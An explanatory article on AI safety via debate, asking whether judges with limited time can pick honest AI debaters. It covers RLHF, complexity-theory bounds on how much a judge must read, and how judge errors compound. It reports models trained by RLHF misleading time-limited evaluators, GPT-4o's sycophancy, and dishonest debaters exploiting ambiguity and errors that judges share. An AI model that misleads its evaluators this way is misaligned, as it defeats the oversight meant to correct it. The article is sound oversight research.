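# Can a human with limited time judge an AI debate?

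## What debate asks of its judge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who is less capable than either decides which of them wins. The winner earns a reward, which shapes how the systems behave afterward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and intended the judge to be a person. It is one of several proposals for scalable oversight, the task of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

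*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety plans, describes people as having good reasoning abilities "but limited patience and attention." If a human judge with those limits cannot pick the right winner often enough, debate trains the AI systems toward the wrong thing.

### Why ordinary human feedback weakens

Developers already train AI systems on human judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the principal paradigm for fine-tuning AI models. People rate or compare a sample of a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model until its outputs score well with the reward model. Much of the technique's appeal is that rating an answer is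 usually quicker and cheaper than writing one.

When a rater cannot check an answer, the reward goes to whatever looks right, which encourages a model in training to widen the gap between looking right and being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured that gap under time limits. In the study, 35 freelancers had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces), and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each short program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved the models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task and reward, but the outputs were barely more correct. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one of the reading set-ups and by 18.3 percentage points in programming.

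People who read the same passages without a time limit supplied the correct labels for the reading questions, so the questions were answerable. But people with three minutes could not answer them reliably against a model that training had made more convincing.

A milder version of the problem appeared in a released product in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and readily agreed with them. OpenAI concluded that an extra reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, may have contributed to this.

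One remedy is to help the rater. Shah and colleagues use the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even an expert lawyer would need a very long time to verify one. But if a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, the lawyer can read those lines and quickly decide whether the flaw is real. The criticism might also be mistaken or misleading, and then the rater needs someone to criticize it in turn. Debate lets this exchange continue.

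### One debate, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether it can leave its office in June 2028 without paying a penalty. Two copies of an AI model have read the entire lease and its amendments, which total 600 pages. The judge is an office manager who has ten minutes to spare and has not read any of the documents.

The organizers assign "yes" to debater A and "no" to debater B, and the two take turns making short statements. A says that clause 14 lets the tenant leave on that date with notice, and that the tenant gave notice in September 2027. B replies that clause 14 requires twelve months' notice and the tenant gave nine. A answers that a later amendment cut the period to six months. B points out that the amendment covers only the ground floor, and this tenant rents the second. A has no reply. The office manager reads the one sentence of the amendment that B quoted, checks the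 floor on the first page of the lease, and rules for B.

The verdict determines each debater's reward. The game is zero-sum, so if B wins, B might get +1 and A −1. The judge can also give a probability instead of a verdict. In the version that *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes, a judge who is 75% confident in one answer gives its debater a small reward and the opponent a small penalty. A learning algorithm then makes the debaters more likely to use the kinds of argument that won, and the process repeats over a great many questions.

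Experimenters assign answers to debaters mostly for convenience. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. The judge follows a plain instruction, such as to reward whichever debater said "the most useful true thing." The debates take place during training. Afterward, the system can state its answer without an opponent or a judge, so people don't have to spend time judging every time it is used.

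### Why the judge need not solve the problem

The office manager never worked out what the lease as a whole implies, and under the 2018 proposal a judge shouldn't need to. All the points and counterpoints about a question form a branching tree, usually far too large for anyone to read, and a debate follows a single branch. If both debaters are strong, that branch is evidence about the rest of the tree, because if A had a better argument for "yes", it would have used it. For the same reason, a debater that drops one line of argument and starts another should lose. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice at the board game Go, who can't tell whether a master's move is good but can count the score when the game is over.

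All of this depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the judge might check, whereas the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim holds, the hope is that honesty wins at every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. Both debaters would then be telling the truth as convincingly as they can. In support of the claim, the paper proves that debate with an idealized judge who never errs can settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, but it treats the claim as an empirical question for real judges.

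The paper acknowledges that debate could fail. A debater could begin with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and perhaps no rebuttal would change the judge's mind. A debate could also run to a hundred statements when the judge can keep only three in mind. According to the paper, a debate that ends with the debaters admitting that the question is too hard does no harm, but successful lies "could be disastrous."

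### The first judge was an image classifier

The experiment in the 2018 paper used a neural network as the judge, not a human. The task was to identify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. The network had been trained to recognize a digit from a handful of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. With six random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time, and with four, 48.2%.

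In the debate version, both debaters saw the whole image and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They declared their digits and then took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time after six pixels and 85.2% after four.

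The comparison somewhat favors debate, because the unaided classifier had to pick from ten digits, while the debate judge only had to say which of two declared digits fitted better (although the liar could choose whichever false digit worked best). In a harder version, which is closer to the classifier's task, the liar declared nothing and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The honest side won 74.4% of these games with six pixels and 59.7% with four, beating the unaided classifier by 15 and 11.5 points.

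The result is only suggestive about human judges, because the classifier does not tire, has no opinions about digits and decides almost instantly. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, said that the judges should eventually be people, or models trained on a sparse set of human judgments, and conceded that humans "might simply be poor judges." The team had built a website for a game in which people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, but had played it only informally.

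### Speed, accuracy and supply

The assumption that a person with limited time can judge a debate contains three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

- **Speed:** a person can reach a verdict in a short time.
- **Accuracy:** verdicts reached in that time are right often enough to reward honesty.
- **Supply:** developers can collect enough of these verdicts to train a system.

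Speed is the easiest requirement to meet, since anyone can impose a time limit, but a fast judgment is of little use if it is inaccurate. It is hard to say in advance how accurate a judge must be. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suspected that debate would extend what a judge could assess if the judge were above some threshold of ability, and magnify the judge's biases below it. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on, and offered the idea of a threshold only as an intuition.

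The 2018 paper predicted that people would not have enough time to judge every debate, and proposed the same fix as in RLHF: collect some human verdicts, train a model to predict them, and let that model judge the rest. This reduces the human time that debate needs, but the model also learns the mistakes in the human verdicts, so it cannot correct for judges who consistently err in one direction.

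Developers can also replace human judges entirely with a language model, which serves as a stand-in judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model through debates about mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They sampled the judge eight times for each debate, so a side that won six of the eight votes received a reward of 0.75 and the other side received 0.25. Having people judge every debate in a training run eight times would cost much more. Results from a stand-in judge bear on the speed, accuracy and supply of human judges only if people would have judged in much the same way.

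"Limited time" is also ambiguous. It can mean the minutes one verdict takes, the total hours people spend across a training run, or the amount of text a judge has to read. Limiting one doesn't necessarily limit the others. At ten minutes each, 50,000 verdicts take more than 8,300 hours. Preparation adds hours that timing a single debate would miss. Bowman, describing a study with student debaters, said people came in for several hours a week over several months.

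*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) measures how much oversight a debate requires by the number of bits of the transcript that the judge must inspect. That number is only a rough guide to the judge's time, because a judge might need only one sentence of a lease amendment and still take twenty minutes to understand it.

Experiments differ in which of these quantities they restrict. Wen and colleagues limited minutes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, limited text. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge read about 600 words of argument. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, penalized judges for each extra round. A judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the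 correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. For a judge with 80% confidence in the correct answer, one more round improves the score only if it raises that confidence to more than about 83%. This rule rewards stopping early but not thinking quickly, and participants could take their turns whenever they liked. Good accuracy under it is therefore evidence about short debates, but little evidence about hurried judges.

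### What an experiment has to compare

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final verdict is correct. It means little on its own, because random guessing between two answers gets 50%, and a well-informed judge might get 80% without hearing the debate.

The direct-answer baseline is the judge's accuracy on the same questions with no debate or other help. Only improvement over that baseline counts in debate's favor. Carro and colleagues measure this improvement by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate, which also shows how many judges the debate led away from a correct answer.

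Even if debate improves on the baseline, the opponent may not be the reason, since any conversation with a knowledgeable AI might have helped as much. Consultancy tests for this. A single AI, the consultant, argues to the judge for one assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person faces one expert who may be misleading them. They doubled the consultant's length limits so the judge would get as much argument per round as from two debaters.

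Consultancy is easy to beat, though. The consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it will score 50%, which can be worse than having no help. Real assistants are presumably right more often than that. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call consultancy a likely weak baseline for this reason and regard a clear win over direct answering as stronger evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does not force the consultant to argue for wrong answers, so its consultancy condition differs from debate mainly in lacking a critic.

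Finally, the debaters must know something the judge doesn't, or the judge wouldn't need them. Experimenters usually create this gap by letting only the debaters see a source text. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories, whose plots nobody could guess from general knowledge, and in 91% of their debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge needs some guaranteed evidence of this kind, because argument alone can't establish something like the result of a coin toss the judge didn't see.

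Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient but imperfect way to imitate the gap between a human judge and a future AI. It limits what the judge knows without weakening the judge's reasoning, whereas a future AI might also reason better and be more persuasive than the judge. Shah and colleagues see the opposite drawback in using a weaker language model as the judge, since it may follow arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Carro and colleagues hid nothing from their human judges. They had Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technical subjects that few laypeople know about, so their experiment used the existing gap between an ordinary person and a capable model.

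## How little the judge needs to read, in theory

Theorists of debate replace the human judge with a computer program and work out how hard a question the program can settle by watching two debaters. Since 2018 they have measured the judge's work by running time, questions put to a person, and bits read. In the most recent version, a judge can settle a dispute over a million-step calculation by reading 23 bits, less than three letters of plain text.

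### P, NP and PSPACE

Computer scientists sort questions by how the effort of answering them grows as the questions get longer. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. One example is whether a number is prime. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. One example is whether a map can be colored with three colors so that no two neighbors match. The proof is such a coloring, which can be very hard to find but is easy to check by comparing each region with its neighbors.

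PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps if the description of its state stays small.

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time and returns true or false. Without help, *H* can answer only questions in P. If an AI supplies a proof *x*, *H* can settle questions in NP, because it only has to check *x*. Adding an opponent lets *H* settle harder questions. Debater A picks *x*, debater B picks a reply *y*, and *H* decides who wins. A can be sure of winning only if some *x* survives every possible *y*. For example, a person choosing a vacation who hears only "Alaska" can't tell whether there is a better destination. But if B may name a rival,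 and the person can rank any two places, A is sure to win only if it names the best place at the start.

Each further turn adds a layer, giving a chain of the form "there is a move for A such that, whatever B replies, there is a move for A", and so on. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. The proof takes two lines because a textbook theorem lets us rewrite any PSPACE question as a chain of this form with a polynomial-time check at the end. A chooses at each "there is", B chooses at each "whatever", and the debater with the true answer has a winning strategy.

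The paper illustrates this with counting primes. As a small case, suppose A claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. A must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers 11 below 32 and 8 from 32 up. The true figures are 11 and 7, so B picks the upper half. A splits that half into 4 and 4, where the truth is 4 and 3, and B again picks the false part. After six splits, A is left claiming that 63 is prime. The judge has only had to check six additions, none harder than 11 + 8, and must now recognize that 63 is 7 × 9.

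Doubling the range adds only one split. For the primes below 2³⁰⁰, the debate takes 300 splits, even though that range contains more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Why polynomial time is not an hour

In the 2³⁰⁰ debate, the judge has to check 300 sums of numbers up to about ninety digits long and then test one number of that length for primality. A computer would finish in well under a second, but a person with a pencil would not finish in an hour. The task is polynomial-time for both, which means that the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but doesn't limit how many minutes it takes.

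Even work that grows as a low power of *n* can be too much for a human judge. Suppose the 600-page lease has 6,000 clauses and the judge has to compare every clause with every other. The number of comparisons grows only with the square of the number of clauses, but it is still about 18 million. At ten seconds each, they would take 50,000 hours.

Irving and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for a judge who sees only a few consecutive statements at a time, because the judge can check the rules locally and then look at the result. They suspect that people would find this unnatural and might make more errors.

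The debaters are idealized too. To play the prime-counting game honestly, a debater has to know how many primes lie in enormous ranges. For numbers of this size, the best method the paper cites takes roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps, which is more than any AI system could carry out. The paper describes its complexity arguments as "analogies only."

### Counting questions put to a person

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dealt with both problems in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. They also separated the person from the program. The person is modeled as an oracle, a black box that takes a short question and answers yes or no, while a computer handles the rules and the bookkeeping. The judge can put only a limited number of questions to this human-judgment oracle.

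Three quantities describe a protocol: the honest debater's running time, the judge's running time, and the number of questions the judge asks the oracle. The honest debater must win with probability clearly above one half, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This requirement is a precise version of the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The debaters may also consult the oracle, but they do this by predicting what people would say, based on what they learned in training. Only the judge's questions go to real people. Training therefore requires only as many human answers as the judge asks questions, however much computing the debaters do.

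Suppose a task takes *T* steps, each of which a person could check. Debater A writes out all *T* steps, debater B names one step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. The number of questions a person must answer is the same whether *T* is a hundred or a hundred million. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than *T*.

This protocol relies on cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced in *Writeup* (2020) after running debates between people at OpenAI. Dishonest debaters kept exploiting ambiguity by claiming, when challenged, to have meant whatever suited them. Cross-examination lets a debater question several copies of its opponent that cannot see one another's answers, so a liar must settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none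 of the judge's time.

Another version, without cross-examination, works like the prime-counting game. A states what the calculation looked like at its midpoint, B says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until one step remains. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' slides on the work, the judge checks about log *T* of these intermediate states, or about 20 for a million steps.

People disagree with each other, so the 2023 paper also covers an oracle that says yes only with some probability. Its example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A goes through the studies and excludes one because its method is clearly flawed. A must also predict how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If B disputes the prediction, the judge asks human raters. A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, B wins.

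Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long task, so the theorem requires a limit, *K*, on how sensitive the task is to them. If every probability shifts by at most some small amount, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human answers then grows with *K*² and does not depend on the length of the task. The protocol saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, *T*. For a million steps, *K* must be well below 1,000.

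The number of human answers the judge needs is fixed, but it can still be large. The protocol as written has the judge draw 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K*. Even if *K* is 1, that is about 20 million human answers about a single disputed step. The proof is meant only to show that the number is fixed, and tighter analysis could presumably reduce it a lot. But the protocol compares A's prediction with the human answers to within 1/600, and a poll would need around 360,000 respondents to get its standard error down to even half of that. The claim that a person needs to answer only a handful of questions holds for the version in which people's answers never vary.

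### Why there is an opponent at all

Theorists also want a second debater because they treat the person as a black box. The 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted AI could convince a polynomial-time judge of any truth in PSPACE. But its proof translates the judge's program into algebra, and nobody can do that to a person. With two competing debaters, the result holds even when the judge is a black box.

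Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They build protocols with a single AI for tasks that are robust, meaning the final answer stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. The judge can then spot-check the answers. If the result stays the same when 1% of the answers are wrong, the judge needs about a hundred checks, up to a constant factor. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes anyway, and that organizers can often create it by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

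Their approach can't cover every task, and they cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-AI protocol works for every task that consults an oracle. If the outcome depends on every answer being right, a judge who hears from only one AI has to check them all. With a second AI that knows which answer is wrong and argues against the first, the judge needs to check only that answer. This is the strongest theoretical reason for having an opponent.

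### Counting the bits the judge reads

Doubly-efficient debate focuses on how many questions a person is asked. *Debate is efficient with your time* counts everything the judge reads, including the part that shows where to look.

The paper considers a function *f* that takes *n* input bits and returns 0 or 1. One debater argues for 0 and the other for 1, and they take turns writing bits to a transcript, which can be as long as they like. The judge then reads single bits from the input or the transcript, choosing each one based on what it has already read, and gives a verdict. The debate is valid if, for every input, the debater with the true answer can force the correct verdict whatever the other writes. The debate query complexity of *f*, written DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits a judge needs to read for the debate to be valid.

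The main upper bound comes from circuits. A circuit computes *f* with a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The size of the circuit is its number of gates, and the paper proves that

DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂(size) + 3.

The proof is a cross-examination in which A argues that the answer is 0 and B that it is 1:

1. A writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
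2. B names one gate. It can be a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or the final gate if A has written 1 there.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, the value A gave it, and the values of its two inputs. B wins if the value breaks the gate's rule or if the final gate shows 1. Otherwise A wins.

If the true answer is 0, A can write the true values and B will find nothing to attack. If the true answer is 1 and A writes the true values, the final gate shows 1 and B names it. If A instead writes a false value somewhere, the first gate with a false value has true inputs, so its value cannot follow from them, and B names that gate.

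In a circuit with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, A writes one value for each gate. B needs 20 bits to name one gate, because 20 bits have 2²⁰ possible combinations. The judge reads those 20 bits, one bit for the gate's value and two for its inputs, for a total of 23. Doubling the circuit adds one bit, so a circuit 1,024 times as large needs only 33.

For shallow circuits, another method can let the judge read less. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow until they reach a bit of the original question, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one more bit than the depth of the circuit, which is the number of gates on its longest path. But for a circuit of a million gates that is 1,000 gates deep, the judge would read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for the method of naming a faulty gate.

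The judge can't read much less than this. Each bit read has two possible values, so a judge who reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ places it could ever look. If the answer depends on every one of the *n* input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ *n*, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. A judge that chooses at random where to look, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

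*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) showed that a judge who flips a few coins can decide any PSPACE question by reading a constant number of bits of a debate. This doesn't contradict the 2026 result, because the 1995 count leaves out the bits the judge reads from the question and the 2026 count includes them.

It may be very hard to prove that even one quickly computable function requires the judge to read noticeably more than the minimum. A proof that such a function requires log₂ *n* + 6 bits would also prove that any circuit computing it has at least 8*n* gates, but the best lower bound of this kind that the paper cites is about 5*n*.

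### What a logarithmic number of bits can decide

The paper's main theorem is that a judge who reads O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most some constant multiple of log *n*, can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer a reference sheet of polynomial length, which is the same for all inputs of the same length.

To show that O(log *n*) bits are enough, the proof starts from the 2018 debate, where the judge may have a lot to compute. A also writes out the judge's computation, gate by gate, and B points to one faulty gate. A judge whose computation takes *m* gates can then be replaced by one that reads log₂ *m* + 3 bits. For the other direction, a judge who reads *a* log₂ *n* bits could look at no more than about *n*^*a* positions in the transcript, so the debaters can leave out the rest. The judge's decision procedure then fits into a table of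 polynomial size, which serves as the reference sheet.

So anything that debate can decide efficiently, it can decide with the judge reading very little. For an input of *n* bits, the new judge reads O(log *n*) bits, where the constant depends on the problem. If the input is a million bits and the original judge's computation takes *n*³ gates, the new judge reads 63 bits. The paper's conclusion overstates the result by putting the figure at around 20 queries for a million-bit input, regardless of how complex the problem is.

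Sixty-three bits is still very little to read, but A would have to write about 10¹⁸ gate values to make it possible. The judge can read so little because the debaters do the rest of the work, and the theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open whether debaters with realistic limits could keep the judge's reading this low, and how the number of bits changes when the judge also has to consult people about their values.

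### Arguments too large to write out

Doubly-efficient debate has a similar difficulty, since A has to produce every step in a form a person could check. If a claim rests on 99 smaller claims, each of those on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. In a recursive debate, A states only the 99 claims beneath the one in dispute and B picks one of them, so the debate can reach the bottom in three rounds. But B may not know which claim to pick if the argument is obfuscated, meaning that it contains a flaw neither debater can efficiently locate.

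*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a way around this, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on it. In the new protocol, B doesn't need to know where the flaw is. It picks a smaller claim at random, and the rules make A argue in a way that gives a random pick a fair chance of success.

One example is a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and A asserts that 66 of them qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so A is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. B picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't qualify. But if A asserts that 50 qualify, a single error could overturn the result, and B's chance of finding it might be only one in 50. The rules let B object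 that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and A then loses immediately.

The paper measures this with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each smaller claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of claims whose reversal would flip the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights of all the claims is ρ. If A's conclusion is false, the claims A got wrong form one of these sets. B picks a claim with probability proportional to its weight, so B's chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. For example, ρ is 4 when two thirds of the papers support a majority claim, and *n* when a conclusion needs all of *n* claims to be true.

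B's chance of ending on a false claim after *d* rounds is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, that minimum is one in 64. About 293 repetitions would then catch a false answer with 99% probability, while an exhaustive check would cover 970,299 claims. Even one run slightly favors honesty, because an honest debater with a suitable argument never loses.

Whether a person has to judge 293 claims or only one depends on how accurately B can predict what people would say. If its predictions are accurate, B can run most of the search itself and show the judge a claim it has already identified as false. Otherwise, people have to do more of the checking.

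The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They apply to each question rather than to an average over many, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does. Li and colleagues also prove that the protocol is "instance optimal", meaning that for any particular argument tree, no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can succeed with substantially fewer than ρ^*d queries, counting both B's and the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same example by asking a person one question, but the debaters would first have to work through all 970,299 claims.

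But many sound arguments are sensitive. If a proof has 1,000 steps and every one is necessary, ρ is 1,000 and picking steps at random saves nothing. If the organizers set the limit on ρ below 1,000, an honest debater who presents the proof in this form loses. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, predicts that most real computations will include at least one unstable step, such as an early restatement of the problem that, if wrong, ruins everything after it. The agenda also describes every debate protocol it lists, up to and including prover-estimator debate, as insufficient in some way.

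### What the theorems assume

All of these results start from a task that someone has already divided into checkable steps, as a circuit is but a question about a lease or a medical treatment is not. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes the usual starting point as a procedure that is impractical to run in full, with debate as a way to skip most of it. This approach requires that such a procedure exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 theorems cover only work that a person could have verified by reading all of it, and that a very capable AI might reach answers through reasoning that can't be put in a form short enough for a human to check.

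The theorems also require a debater who can point the judge to the faulty step. This is easy in a circuit, since B names a gate and A can't change the subject. It was harder in Barnes and colleagues' debates on short, tricky physics problems, where dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but in the early free-form debates even very capable and motivated judges were unreliable after about an hour. This was the team's informal experience, not a controlled measurement, but it led them to add the formal rules and cross-examination.

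Finally, the judge has to be right about the one step it sees. In the circuit debate, the judge applies a rule with four possible inputs. In the doubly-efficient model, the judge is right by definition, because the oracle's answers count as correct. A person who misjudges the step gets the entire debate wrong, since they have read nothing else that could correct the mistake.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the number of bits is a poor guide to how many minutes the judge needs. Of the 23 bits in the million-gate example, 20 are an address that software could look up, so the judge only has to compare three bits with a rule. In the model, the judge also already knows what each gate does and which wires feed it. A sentence in an argument has no such fixed rule, and its meaning depends on what came before. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, the judge decides the debate on its final round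 but may have to read the earlier rounds to understand the claims in it. A debater's argument in a single round can be 250 characters long, which is 2,000 bits as plain text.

Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow the dispute to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", which the judge could check by its logical form without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people are any good at checking inferences this way.

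## What happens when the judge makes mistakes

The harm from a judge's mistakes depends on whether they are random or systematic. A random error is one that another judge, or the same judge on another day, might not repeat. For example, a tired office manager might skip the word "not" in a clause of the lease. A systematic error is one that judges predictably share. If the lease counts notice from the day the letter arrives, but nearly everyone assumes it runs from the day the tenant posts it, asking more office managers won't help.

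### Random errors and majority votes

Suppose each judge is wrong 20% of the time. A majority of three is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%.

If every judge has a 20% chance of error on every question, and the judges err independently, a majority vote of five judges is wrong 5.8% of the time and a majority vote of eleven is wrong 1.2% of the time. But if the judges all get the same fifth of the questions wrong, each still has a 20% error rate, and a majority vote is wrong 20% of the time however many judges there are.

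Voting also makes the verdict less reliable when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge is independently wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is wrong 75% of the time. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell cite in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* as a reason for both hope and caution about teams of judges.

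Training can tolerate a lot of random error even without a vote. If a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, an honest debater who wins 80% of the time averages 0.6 per debate. The noise slows learning but doesn't change which strategy gets the higher reward. According to Barnes and colleagues, optimal play is honest if the judge prefers honesty more than half the time against every dishonest strategy.

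In principle, then, 51% accuracy could be enough, but the judge has to reach it in every debate, which is difficult. A judge who is right in 90% of debates but always falls for one trick doesn't meet this condition, because debaters in training will find the trick and use it all the time.

### Errors that judges share

Now suppose that judges almost never make random errors, but all of them give the same wrong answer to 1% of small questions. If these questions are scattered independently, the chance that an argument with 100 steps contains at least one of them is

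1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634, or 63%.

The chance rises above 50% at 69 steps. If the misjudged questions cluster instead, for example because they all involve probability, more arguments will contain none of them and a few will contain many.

A misjudged step can decide the debate only if a debater also knows which step it is and can lead the debate there. Suppose A honestly writes out a correct argument of 100 steps, and B knows that people wrongly reject step 58. B disputes that step, and the judge wrongly rejects it and rules for B. A judge who had checked one step at random would have made this mistake only 1% of the time. Debate saves the judge time by sending them to a single decisive step, but letting a debater choose that step can turn a 1% error rate into a 63% chance that an honest argument loses. A dishonest A can also exploit the judge's errors, by building a case for a false answer in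 which the only false step is one that people accept.

An honest debater can partly defend against the judge's mistakes by choosing an argument the judge will assess correctly. If the judge has a 1% chance of misjudging each step, and the true answer has five unrelated arguments of 100 steps each, there is a 90% chance that at least one argument contains no misjudged step. But to pick that argument, the honest debater has to predict people's mistakes as accurately as its opponent does, and many true answers don't have five unrelated arguments.

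The theorems about debate don't account for judge mistakes. They assume the oracle is always right, so a debater who wins by exploiting a shared human error counts as the honest one.

### A threshold of competence

Irving and Askell suggest that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and they base this on two kinds of flawed judge. An honest debater can help the first kind, who is biased but willing to adjust when somebody points out the bias, or who can check facts but doesn't know which ones to check. The second kind has so much confirmation bias that they accept misleading evidence and won't listen to an explanation of why it is wrong. The best strategy against this judge is to exploit the bias, so training makes the debaters more misleading than they were at the start.

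Irving and Askell warn that the threshold might differ so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. One reason to expect this is that a judge who is accurate enough for short arguments could be far from accurate enough for long ones. If the chance of meeting a misjudged step is to stay below 10%, judges can share errors on about 1% of small questions when arguments have ten steps, but on only about 0.1% when they have a hundred.

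A judge can also fail by misunderstanding the question. Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates about theoretical computer science, with experts as debaters and laypeople as judges. In one, even the layperson who was present throughout picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected this simple mistake. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions during the debate, then showed the transcript to other judges.

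They also warn that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might find that honesty wins, but miss that debaters with more practice would learn to lie successfully. Judges' accuracy against unpracticed liars is therefore likely to overstate their accuracy against trained ones. More hopefully, they compare judging with forecasting, where some amateurs consistently outperform professionals and a short course in probability still improves people's forecasts one or two years later. There might also be "superjudges" whom developers could find or train.

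### How dishonest debaters misled people in 2019

Judges made systematic errors in OpenAI's 2019 experiments with human debaters. Barnes and colleagues first planned to have debaters exchange statements of up to 350 characters and show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They meant to compare the workers' accuracy with their accuracy before seeing anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters, but even after an hour of effort their verdicts weren't reliable.

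The physics problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

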